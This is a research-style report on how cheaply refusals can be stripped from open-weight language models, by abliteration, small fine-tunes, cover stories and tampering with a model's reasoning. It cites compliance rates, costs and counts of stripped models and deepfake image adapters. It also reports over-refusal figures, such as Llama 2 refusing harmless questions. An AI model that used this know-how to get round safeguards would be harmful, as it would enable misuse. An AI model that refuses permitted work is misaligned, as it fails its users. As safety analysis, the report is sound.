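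Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with its own API-served Claude models. In simulated misuse, with 50 attempts per approach, GLM-5.3 complied 64% of the time when given a false cover story and 92% of the time when the researchers tampered with its written reasoning. The abliterated version complied every time. Claude refused when given the cover story. The researchers couldn't try the other two approaches on Claude because the API doesn't allow that kind of tampering or give access to the weights.

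Two of the three results reflect what each developer lets users control, so only the cover story compares how the models behave. Even in that test, Anthropic's other safeguards were also protecting Claude. With 50 attempts, GLM-5.3's true rate for the cover story could be anywhere from about 50% to 76%. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and doesn't release its own weights, so it has a commercial interest in the contrast.

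In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around refusals. The assessment found the previous model moderately resistant to publicly known jailbreaks. CAISI didn't test a version with its refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

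### Cheaper edits, larger models

Llama 2 70B was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it in 2023. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable when Z.ai released it in June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, GLM-5.2 has about 744 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as Llama 2 70B. So although removing refusals from a model of a given size now costs less, the cost for a model at or near the top of the open-weight field has risen from less than $200 to between $1,200 and $4,400.

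Size explains only part of the increase. If GLM-5.3 is about as large as GLM-5.2, it has some 11 times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B. Anthropic used about 2,900 times as much GPU time as Volkov did on that model, and an experienced team would still have used 800 times as much. The rest of the gap probably reflects what each total includes. Anthropic's estimate for a second attempt implies its figure includes a good deal of trial and error, which Volkov's 45 minutes seems to leave out. Mistakes also use more GPU time on large models. At 8 bits per parameter, a model of GLM-5.2's size fills ten 80 GB GPUs, so an hour spent on a failed edit wastes ten GPU-hours.

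Models of a given ability have also become smaller. Volkov notes that the original Llama at 65 billion parameters, Llama 3 at 8 billion and Microsoft's Phi-3 at 3.8 billion all scored about 68% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. That is a 17-fold reduction in little more than a year. By 2024, someone who wanted an unrestricted model at that level could strip the refusals from a much smaller one, which would have needed less computing even if the methods hadn't improved.

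The cost of removing refusals therefore depends on what the user wants the model to do. Removal costs about a dollar for a task that last year's small models can handle, but thousands of dollars for one that only the strongest open model can handle. If someone else has already published a stripped copy of that model, the user pays nothing.

Running the stripped model then becomes the larger expense. Ten 80 GB GPUs at $2 an hour each cost $20 an hour, so renting them for nine days costs as much as Anthropic's removal. For an experienced team, whose removal would cost less, rental would match that cost in two and a half days. People who download a stripped copy for free have the same running costs.

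### How much ability does a model lose?

Most published tests have found that removing refusals does little damage to a model's other abilities, which makes removal more worrying. Lermen and colleagues' altered Llama 2 70B scored slightly higher than the original on MMLU (63%, up from 62%) and on a test of everyday reasoning (83%, up from 82%). Volkov found minimal losses for Llama 3 on shortened versions of similar tests.

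These tests mostly use multiple-choice questions, which show whether a model still knows things but not whether it can carry out a long task. They can also miss damage confined to one area. A widely downloaded abliterated version of Qwen3.5-27B scored 83.8% on MMLU, against 84.4% for the original, a difference that could be noise. But on TruthfulQA, whose questions have popular but wrong answers, its score fell from 40.3% to 34.5%. The edit may have made the model more inclined to agree with common beliefs, or may simply have been crude, as its maker acknowledged.

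Abliteration tools try to limit side effects by checking how far an edit shifts the first word of the model's reply to ordinary requests, but in Young's tests this check didn't reliably limit the loss of ability. A user who relies on it could end up with a model that is less capable than it appears. Anthropic's result for GLM-5.3, as Vonk describes it, covers only science questions, so it doesn't show how well the stripped model would manage hours of independent work.

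### What the compliance rate misses

The measured compliance rate depends on how refusals are counted. The simplest method searches answers for phrases such as "I cannot help." In an informal comparison that Young cites, this method found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests, while a language model acting as judge found more than 33. Young also cites a study that measured how well such methods agree with people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Phrase matching scored 0.37, the automatic judge that Young used scored 0.61, and judges trained for the purpose scored about 0.81.

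In Young's experiments, phrase matching came close to the automatic judge on average but differed from it by 7 percentage points for a typical model. An error of that size hardly matters when refusals fall from 95% to 0.6%, but it matters much more when two removal methods leave refusal rates of 5% and 10%, or when the figure for GLM-5.3 is somewhere between 2% and 12%.

Even a perfect count of refusals leaves out whether the answers are right, and Volkov warns that a model could score highly while producing gibberish. The useful quantity for someone planning harm is

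*P*(useful answer) = *P*(complies) × *P*(answer is correct and usable, if it complies)

Removing refusals mainly raises the first factor, the compliance rate. Suppose a small stripped model complies with 98% of requests but gives a usable answer to only 10% of those, so it helps with 9.8% of all requests. A larger model that still refuses half of requests but answers 60% of the rest correctly helps with 30%. Judged by compliance rate, the small model looks about twice as dangerous as the larger one, but it is only about a third as dangerous when measured by the share of requests it helps with, which is what matters.

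Removing refusals can make a model comply with many more unsafe requests without making it much more capable. In one experiment that Young cites, an edit raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, while its score on a set of security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, abliterated code-writing models agreed to insert security flaws into programs, but how often they succeeded depended on their size.

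Researchers can rarely publish a full check of harmful answers, because a list of which ones were correct would itself be dangerous. They can instead train a model to refuse something harmless, attack that refusal, and safely mark the answers. In one such study, cited by Young, jailbreaks cut the accuracy of the answers by up to 92%. CAISI found a similar effect in GLM-5.2, whose answers to malicious hacking requests usually became less detailed under the most effective jailbreak. CAISI's biology test, however, measures compliance and detail but not accuracy.

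These last two results come from prompts that leave the weights unchanged. A prompt that disguises a request can make a model misinterpret it, a problem users can avoid with a stripped model by asking in plain words. Removing refusals probably reduces accuracy less than such prompts do, as the multiple-choice results suggest, but few published tests have measured the loss on the tasks that matter most.

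### Compared with the developer's budget

Some comparisons set the cost of removal against everything the developer spent. Volkov opens by noting that Meta hires hundreds of people to assess its models' answers. He then undoes the resulting safety training in minutes. Lambert estimated that all of Llama 2's post-training cost $10 million to $20 million, which is at least 50,000 times a removal budget of $200.

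The ratio is very rough. Lambert calls his figures guesses, and Meta's total includes staff, while the $200 paid only for a GPU and data. Most of Meta's money also went toward making Llama 2 helpful, which the person removing refusals wants to keep. For the safety work, *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected prompts designed to provoke bad answers, along with examples of safe answers, and trained a separate reward model for safety. Meta also had the model answer with a written safety instruction in place, then trained it to give the same answers without the instruction.

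Suppose safety work took just 1% of the budget, or $100,000 to $200,000, which is surely too low. It would still cost 500 to 1,000 times as much as the $200 removal. Adding $10,000 for the time of the person doing the removal would reduce that to about 10 to 20 times. Removal is cheaper on all these assumptions, but how much cheaper depends mostly on which costs each side counts.

Meta's spending affects every copy of the model that people don't modify, while a person who pays to remove refusals gets one altered copy.

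### Below the European Union's threshold

Removing refusals takes so little computing power that it generally doesn't trigger the duties that the European Union's AI Act puts on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting how they trained them. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model generally counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

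Removing refusals takes far less compute than this. Even a two-week pretraining run on 10,000 chips, at the low end of the range that Bengio and colleagues give, would use 3.36 million GPU-hours, and a third of that is 1.12 million. Anthropic's 2,200 GPU-hours are about 0.2% of that threshold, assuming similar chips. They would exceed the threshold only if the original model had taken less than 6,600 GPU-hours to train. Abliteration might count for even less, because it involves no ordinary training and the guideline measures training compute.

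The threshold uses computing power to estimate how much a modification has changed a model. That makes sense for adding new abilities, which usually takes a lot of training, but not for removing refusals. Lowering the threshold enough to catch Volkov's 45-minute run on one GPU would also catch most other retuning, including the $20 run on Tinker and a small company's adapter for legal drafting. A rule aimed at stripped models would have to be based on how the modified model behaves.

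## Why does removing refusals take less work than training them?

Safety tuning uses thousands or even millions of examples, yet in 2023 fine-tuning on ten examples undid most of it in one leading model. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) listed this gap as a question that needed more research. Some later explanations concern what people training or removing refusals want from the model, and others concern how refusals work inside it. Each explains part of the gap, but the gap looks much smaller when removing refusals is compared with restoring them instead of training them for the first time.

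### Only one side has to tell requests apart

Safety tuning has to teach a model to answer a question about killing a Python process but refuse one about killing a person, and to make such distinctions across all subjects and phrasings. Someone who strips refusals wants the model to answer both, so they don't have to teach it the difference.

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. The table applies the error rates that Al Hasan and Biswas measured for three small models, and adds two hypothetical models that treat all requests alike.

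| Model | Harmless requests refused (of 9,900) | Harmful requests answered (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 9,900 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,101 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 26 | 30 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 100 |

A developer wants a model to answer few harmful requests and refuse few harmless ones. Llama-3-8B answers about 29 fewer harmful requests than DeepSeek-R1-7B but refuses 1,075 more harmless ones, or about 37 for each harmful answer it avoids. Someone stripping refusals wants the result in the bottom row, which a model can reach by following one rule for every request.

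The rule in the top row is just as simple. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found 11 patterns in models' internal activity that go with different kinds of refusal, such as refusing hate speech or declining a question that lacks necessary details. Strengthening any of these patterns increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests until the model refused nearly everything. It is easy to make a model refuse almost everything or almost nothing, and the hard part is training it to refuse only the requests it should.

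The training data differ too. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that the refusals to be removed mostly follow a few templates, which gives training a clear, consistent target. Safety data are more varied, and the preferred answer in a pair may be only somewhat safer than the rejected one.

Developers need so much data because models must learn to refuse selectively, but that doesn't explain why a few examples can undo the result. Models seem to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally even after they stop refusing, as the probe experiments showed. They may therefore have less to learn from safety tuning than the table suggests.

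### Stripping teaches the model nothing new

The models that Henderson and colleagues retuned also answered kinds of harmful requests that weren't in the training examples. The researchers concluded that the training had revealed existing behavior. Zhang and colleagues stripped refusals from four models with six training methods and gave the models four tests of general ability. The average score was 74.7 before stripping and between 68.5 and 75.7 afterward, depending on the method.

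A developer also has to protect those abilities while adding refusals. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the loss, known as the alignment tax, as

alignment tax = score before safety tuning − score after safety tuning

on a set of general tests. A model that drops from 70 to 67 has paid a tax of 3 points. Safety tuning that reduces the tax takes more care, and often more data.

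Models also learn to refuse late in training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked Olmo 3 7B across 25 stages of training. The model's internal representation of moral content had almost stopped changing by the end of pretraining, but safety-related refusal depended on a pattern that barely resembled its closest forerunner in the base model (a similarity of 0.155, where 1 means identical). Removing that pattern ended the model's refusals but changed its score on moral judgments by only 2 percentage points.

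A weakness of this explanation is that safety tuning doesn't teach much new knowledge either. Careless retuning can also reduce a model's ability. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary, harmless examples. Its MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they trained an adapter instead, the score after 5,000 examples was still 65.3%.

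### Safety tuning mostly changes the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and safety-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. At each position in a harmful answer, they measured how far the two versions' predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*(w) log( *p*(w) / *q*(w) )

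Here *p*(w) is the probability the tuned model gives token w, *q*(w) is the base model's, and the sum covers every possible token. Suppose a response could begin in only two ways, with a refusal or an answer. If the tuned model gave the refusal a 96% chance and the base model gave it 10%, the divergence would be 2.05. If the two models agreed, it would be 0. In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

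The researchers then supplied the opening of a refusal and let the base models continue. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests without the opening, and to between 2.1% and 16.4% with it, depending on the wording. The model had already learned during pretraining how a refusal usually continues, so safety tuning could get most of its effect by making the model start one.

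Standard training does little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. The example answers people write rarely begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning for the reward model to penalize. In tests that supplied such a beginning, the tuned models continued with harmful content more than half the time. Training Llama 2 7B-Chat on harmful examples changed its opening words the most, and six weight updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

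This is good evidence about two small models from 2023 and 2024, but developers don't have to train that way. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models on safety data in stages and compared them with models trained by standard DPO. Staged training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total, and the effect continued well past the opening of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that a model's internal signal that an answer is harmful gets clearer as the answer goes on, even though the model keeps writing it.

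Changes in how a response opens don't fully explain the loss of refusals. Guo and colleagues supplied a refusal opening to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had lost refusals through harmless training. Unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other, so the second version still answered about a third of requests unsafely after a refusal opening.

### A pull back toward pretraining

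*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining because they learned it from far more data. The paper calls this tendency elasticity and compares it to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches more under the same force.

Their theorem treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. It involves three datasets: a large one for pretraining (*D*₁), a much smaller one for safety tuning (*D*₂) and a still smaller one for later retuning (*D*₃). Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model fits the first two. As *D*₃ grows, both get worse, at rates related by

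*d*γ₂/*dl* = Θ( *k* · *d*γ₁/*dl* )

where *k* is the size of *D*₁ divided by the size of *D*₂, *l* is the size of *D*₃ divided by the size of *D*₂, and Θ means "proportional to, within constant limits." If pretraining used a trillion tokens and safety tuning used 10 million, *k* is 100,000. Retuning would then worsen the fit to the safety data roughly 100,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

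The result assumes that the datasets are distinct and independent, and that each follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few patterns are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues consider the Pareto assumption the main limitation of their theory. The assumption that the model learns from all three datasets together seems at least as serious. Developers train in stages, which gives the latest data far more influence than its size would suggest. If someone mixed ten harmful examples into thousands of safety examples and trained on everything at once, the ten would probably have little effect. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why ten examples matter so much when they come last.

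Ji and colleagues saved models at three points during fine-tuning and trained each to imitate an earlier or later version. Imitating the earlier version produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, but on safety data the difference ranged from 17% down to 0.3%. The two directions also used different text, so some of the difference could be because one text was easier to predict.

A second experiment provides more direct evidence. Models trained on more safe examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when later trained on unsafe ones, before leveling off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining, although the largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion parameters.

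Even if models revert, developers can influence what they revert to. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic text about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data and found that models started post-training with better tendencies.

### Losing refusals by accident

People can weaken a model's refusals without trying to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two models on harmful examples and, separately, on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests and counted the answers that received GPT-4's highest harmfulness rating.

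| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama 2 7B-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama 2 7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. Ten examples were only half as effective on Llama 2, which needed 50 before it gave harmful answers to 80% of test prompts. Harmless data did less damage, but a company fine-tuning a model for its customers might not think to check whether it had weakened the safeguards.

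Researchers disagree about the cause. One theory is that the damage comes from a few unusual examples that conflict with the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 harmless examples with the least conflict. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe answers rose from 0% to 54.2% with those examples, compared with 83.0% for a random selection. Conflict therefore makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes that harmless training starts out in a direction that doesn't affect safety and then curves into one that does. Guo and colleagues trace the damage to the model's last layers, which turn its recognition of harm into a refusal. When they copied the final layer's activity from the undamaged model into the damaged one, the preference for refusing recovered by 96.9%.

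How familiar the training material is to the model also matters. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on its own answers to the questions from Alpaca and Dolly. This did much less damage than training on the original answers, which suggests that the cause is unfamiliar content or formatting rather than the training process itself.

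The size of the effect is hard to measure precisely. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times and changed only the random seed, which affects things such as the order of the examples. After the same training on Dolly, the small Llama model complied with 73% of harmful requests in one run and 82% in another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Every run on the original datasets made the two open-weight models less safe, so the direction of the effect is clear. But a study that trains each model once gives little evidence about a difference of a few percentage points.

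The training method can affect the result far more than the seed does. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training all of Llama 3.1 8B's weights on 100 harmless examples raised its rate of unsafe answers from 6.2% to 75.4%. When they trained an adapter instead, the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

### Restoring refusals can be cheap too

Restoring refusals can take even fewer examples than removing them. After training on 100 harmless examples had damaged a model, Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to reduce its rate of unsafe answers to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, they needed 50.

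Those numbers probably make repair look easier than it is. The safety examples were meant to restore refusals, but the harmless examples hadn't been chosen to remove them. Guo and colleagues also checked the repaired models with tests of general ability, which don't count refusals of harmless requests. A model that refuses anything suspicious would score 0% on unsafe answers, so ten examples may restore refusals without restoring the developer's balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues only partly succeeded in repairing models that had been stripped deliberately. DPO generally restored the most safety but reduced Llama 3.1's general ability.

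Earlier safety training also makes it faster to restore safety after it has been removed. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained base models to behave safely, reversed the training and then repeated it. Models that had received more safety training at first relearned faster, even when their safety scores were matched before retraining, so the original training had a lasting effect that the scores didn't capture. Elasticity alone can't explain this, because it would only pull models back toward pretraining.

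The same thing happened in the other direction. Models trained to misbehave stopped after a few steps of harmless training, but quickly relearned the behavior when trained on the bad examples again. Huang and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters with small amounts of supervised training, and they caution that their theory may not hold at industrial scale.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues stripped refusals from Llama 3.1 8B and then repaired the model, five times in a row. Over successive rounds, the stripped model gave fewer unsafe answers and the repaired model gave more, so neither stripping nor repair gained a lasting advantage. The model's general ability declined modestly.

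Newer models' refusals might be harder to remove if they depended on more of the network. *Minionese* (2026) describes research that found many internal directions able to control refusal, where earlier work had found one. Joad and colleagues found that removing the safety-related pattern left 30% to 50% of refusals in place for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. But removing a pattern drawn from all the refusal categories suppressed refusals much more broadly. In GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in writing before it answers, Reblitz-Richardson found that the reasoning could sway the model toward refusing or complying, so the model may not settle on a refusal at any single point.

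None of this shows that newer models take more work to strip. Young tested this directly by comparing older and newer releases, and found a clear increase in only one of five model families.

### Who changes the weights last

If a little training can either remove a model's refusals or restore them, its behavior depends largely on who trains it last. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it after the developer has. The developer could restore the refusals in a stripped copy with a few examples, but only if the developer had that copy and the person using it wanted them back.

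A provider that serves a model through an API can still intervene after a customer fine-tunes it. In 2023, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca or Dolly through OpenAI's service made it much less safe. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the same two datasets in 2025, it gave fewer harmful answers than it had before fine-tuning. OpenAI's training log listed a safety evaluation, and the researchers suspect that the company had added further safeguards during or after training. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the models and tests differed and OpenAI doesn't disclose the details, but the results are what one would expect if acting last on a model is an advantage.

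The effect of falling costs depends on why safety tuning is at a disadvantage. If the main reason is that it is harder, cheaper data and better methods should narrow the gap. If the main reason is that it comes first, those savings will help people who want to keep a model's refusals but won't stop anyone who wants to remove them. A company whose legal-drafting model has lost refusals by accident can repair it because the company controls the final version, but a hobbyist who strips the same model also controls the final version of their own copy.

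The evidence suggests that most of the work in the first round of safety tuning comes from the difficulty of deciding which requests a model should refuse and teaching it to do so across many subjects. After that, the order of training seems to matter more than difficulty, because a small amount of training can remove refusals or restore many of them. This holds only while later changes take little work, so a safeguard that made retuning harder would reduce the advantage of training last.

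## Who retunes open-weight models, and what do they release?

Most people who strip refusals from open-weight models and publish the results work alone or in small teams. They share their work mainly on Hugging Face, the largest site for downloading open-weight models, where anyone can copy it for free. Companies also retune models, sometimes with very different aims. In 2025, the search company Perplexity removed Chinese political censorship from a leading Chinese model. Others retune image generators to depict real people, nearly all of them women, with no sign that those depicted agreed.

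### Models that never learned to refuse

In 2023 Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, released versions of several open chat models that had never learned to refuse. Many open models at the time learned to chat from ChatGPT's answers, so they also learned its refusals. Hartford trained his versions on similar data without the refusals. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave him a grant to continue, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*.

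In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford accepts that refusals are good in popular public chatbots but argues that uncensored models should exist for other uses. He says ChatGPT's limits reflect American popular culture and a liberal political outlook, and that people of other countries, religions and parties deserve their own models. He also says refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel whose villains commit murder. He thinks a model on his own computer should do what he wants, as his toaster and car do. Finally, he argues that anyone who wants to build different limits needs to start from a model that follows instructions and has no limits yet.

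The complaint about legitimate work was well supported in 2023, when Llama 2 refused 38% of XSTest's harmless questions outright. It applies less to models such as Qwen-2.5-7B, which refused under 1% on a similar test. The toaster argument covers what people do with their own computers, but publishing a stripped model also affects what strangers can do with theirs. The need for a model without limits seems weaker now than in 2023, because a fairly small amount of training can add or remove refusals in a model that already has some.

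Hartford's approach required training a model from its base version. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused requests, and others turned that finding into abliteration. Retuners could then start from a developer's finished model, remove its refusals, and keep the rest of its post-training.

### Counting stripped models

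WYSU reported that Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026. That tenfold growth probably overstates the growth in stripped models overall. Abliteration was new in 2024 and has since overtaken the other ways of removing refusals, so people would otherwise have made some of the 6,000 by fine-tuning.

Other counts use different search terms, so they can't be combined into a single trend. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 models in July 2026 tagged as abliterated or uncensored or with the name of a popular stripping tool. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) had already reported 8,608 by September 2025. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for a longer list of terms, including "roleplay," which can describe a model that writes fiction and still refuses dangerous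 requests. His search would also have missed stripped models with innocuous names.

All these figures count repositories, the folders in which people publish models. Several repositories can hold the same model, because one person strips it and others convert it into formats that suit particular computers. More than half of the 8,608 repositories Sokhansanj counted contained files in a format designed for consumer hardware, and a single account that converts and publishes models in bulk held 1,593 (18.5%). The number of distinct stripped models is therefore probably well below 8,608.

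All 8,608 repositories together made up only about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face at the time. They had 43.1 million downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The number of downloads is also not the number of people, because Hugging Face counts a new download whenever someone fetches the same model onto another machine. Hugging Face had no download figures for 837 of the repositories.

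Of the 1,303 accounts in the study, the top five had 60.6% of the downloads and the top 20 had 85.8%. (The abstract gives the first figure for the top 5% of accounts, or about 65, but the detailed results give it for the top five.) Most of the accounts appear to belong to individuals or small groups, some of whom can't be identified.

The supply of stripped models depends on which base models developers release. New stripped models arrived in waves after major open-weight families launched, and their growth slowed in 2025, when fewer notable base models came out. Llama accounted for about half of the repositories. From March 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models made up 32.1% of new repositories, up from 16.6% before, while the share for Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's refusals may be harder to remove, though a drop in Phi's popularity would also lower its share.

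The most common size for stripped models was about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a good gaming GPU. Most were therefore far less capable than the best open-weight models, but retuners have since published stripped versions of the best models too, including GLM-5.3.

### How often they comply

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 requests, which DeepSeek R1 drafted and he edited by hand. The requests covered fraud, physical harm, discrimination, disinformation and breaches of European and Chinese rules on AI. Nearly all were made without any attempt at a jailbreak. GPT-5 judged the answers and counted partial answers as compliance. On 300 sampled answers, it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time about whether the model had complied. Llama 3.3 70B, which he also tried as a judge, agreed only 68.3% of the time.

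The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. Among the five unmodified models, a small DeepSeek model complied with 39%, and the other four averaged about 14%. The gap was widest for instructions on committing crimes such as fraud, where compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%, and narrowest for requests involving prejudice. Size made no consistent difference, and a 14-billion-parameter model came sixth among the 20. About 3% of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense.

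An average of 80% also means that many models advertised as unrestricted still refuse a fair number of requests. But the figure isn't an average for typical downloads, because Sokhansanj chose large, recent models from each family and didn't weight them by popularity. He also didn't test whether the answers would have worked.

Some of the 50 requests were unsafe only by the standards of the Chinese government, which restricts criticism of the Communist Party and support for Tibetan independence. A model that discusses either topic has a higher compliance rate, though many people outside China would consider its willingness to do so an improvement.

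### Removing one country's censorship

Perplexity retuned DeepSeek R1 to make this kind of improvement. The original model either declined to discuss subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive or gave the government's view. Perplexity wanted to use the model's reasoning in its own products, but its AI team said it couldn't do so "without first mitigating its bias and censorship," according to eWeek. Perplexity published the retuned model's weights under the name R1 1776.

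According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts identified about 300 subjects that China censors. Perplexity built a classifier to find text about them in several languages, used it to collect 40,000 prompts, and trained DeepSeek-R1 on good answers to them. Perplexity's *R1 1776* reports that people and other models judged whether the retuned model's answers to more than 1,000 examples were evasive or sanitized. On mathematics and reasoning, the retuned model did about as well as the original.

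Perplexity used 40,000 prompts, whereas ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. Perplexity may have used more data than it needed, but it also had a harder task. It wanted accurate answers on particular subjects, including some where the original model had learned to repeat an official position. Someone had to choose those subjects and decide what a good answer to each prompt would be, which is more like a developer's safety tuning than general refusal removal.

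R1 1776 is also a narrow change to a finished model, whereas Hartford thought people would need to start from a model without limits. It is less clear how narrow the change turned out to be. Perplexity's published tests cover censored subjects, mathematics and reasoning, but not whether the model became more willing to answer dangerous requests, which is a known side effect of harmless retuning.

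### Adapters that depict real people

People who retune image generators often add abilities to a model as well as getting around its limits. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied models that produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. Most of the models were published on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. The researchers found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" by their makers, with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Of these models, 80% were LoRA adapters.

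An adapter of this kind trains an image generator to depict one particular person. Stripping refusals from a language model mostly exposes knowledge already in the model, but a general image model may not have been trained on any pictures of that person, so the adapter has to add the likeness. Online guides describe making an adapter from a few photographs in about 15 minutes on a consumer computer. Some of the people depicted were hardly public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

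Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labeled 15,349 versions of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They classed 2,083 as deepfake models, and 96% of those depicted women. The release of Flux in August 2024 seems to have mattered a great deal, because Flux produced better images and was cheaper to adapt. Deepfake models made up 29% of the Flux versions, compared with 7% of the Stable Diffusion ones. By December 2024, 44.3% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people.

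It is harder to say how many of these models people use for sexual images. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy," and very few had more explicit tags. But Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave makers a reason to hint at a model's purpose instead of stating it. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, so they could only infer intent from names, tags and descriptions. They also saw only public models, not those that people keep or trade privately.

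The three kinds of retuning differ in almost everything except how easily the results spread:

| | General refusal removal | R1 1776 | Adapters of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model answers most harmful requests | The model discusses about 300 subjects censored in China | An image model learns a person's likeness |
| Who does it | Mostly individuals and small teams | A company | 2,804 Civitai users, half with a single upload |
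| Scale | 8,608 repositories, 43.1 million downloads by September 2025 | One model, about 57,000 downloads in one month | 34,439 models, 14.9 million downloads by the end of 2024 |
| What it takes | About a dollar for a small model, thousands for the largest | 40,000 prompts and good answers to them | About 15 minutes on a consumer computer |
| Source | Sokhansanj | Perplexity; *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* | Hawkins and colleagues |

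### One person pays, everyone copies

Once someone has published a stripped model, its cost can be spread over everyone who uses it:

cost per user = *C*/*n* + *d* + *r*

Here *C* is the cost of stripping the model, *n* is the number of people who use the stripped model, *d* is what each user spends finding and checking a copy, and *r* is what each spends running it. Removing refusals from GLM-5.3 cost Anthropic $4,400. If 1,000 people used a copy that cost that much to make, the stripping would cost $4.40 per person. Each person renting GPUs to run it privately would still pay about $20 an hour.

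The retuner usually pays all of *C*, so people who download a copy get it for free. A further fall in the cost of stripping would not lower the price for them, but it would let more people afford to strip models, do so sooner after a release, and cover models that few people want.

Tips are too small to explain why people do this work for strangers. Civitai lets users tip the makers of models, but all the "Celebrity" models together had earned roughly $1,500, or about 4 cents each. A few very active people still produce a large share of the supply, and one Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the models. Hartford and Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of a popular stripping tool, have political reasons. The work now also brings in some money, and heise online (2026) reported in September on a start-up that earns its income from models whose refusals it removes.

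The cost of checking a copy, *d*, is easy to overlook. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics* compared stripped versions of a small Google model and found that the most popular one was also the most damaged. It had 36 times as many downloads as the runner-up, but its score on a test of school mathematics had fallen by 20.9 percentage points and its score for following instructions by 14.4. It also complied with only 72% of harmful requests. Another version had kept its abilities intact. The comparison attributes the popular version's success to publicity and concludes that "quality does not predict downloads." Several of the other versions were identical or nearly identical copies under different names.

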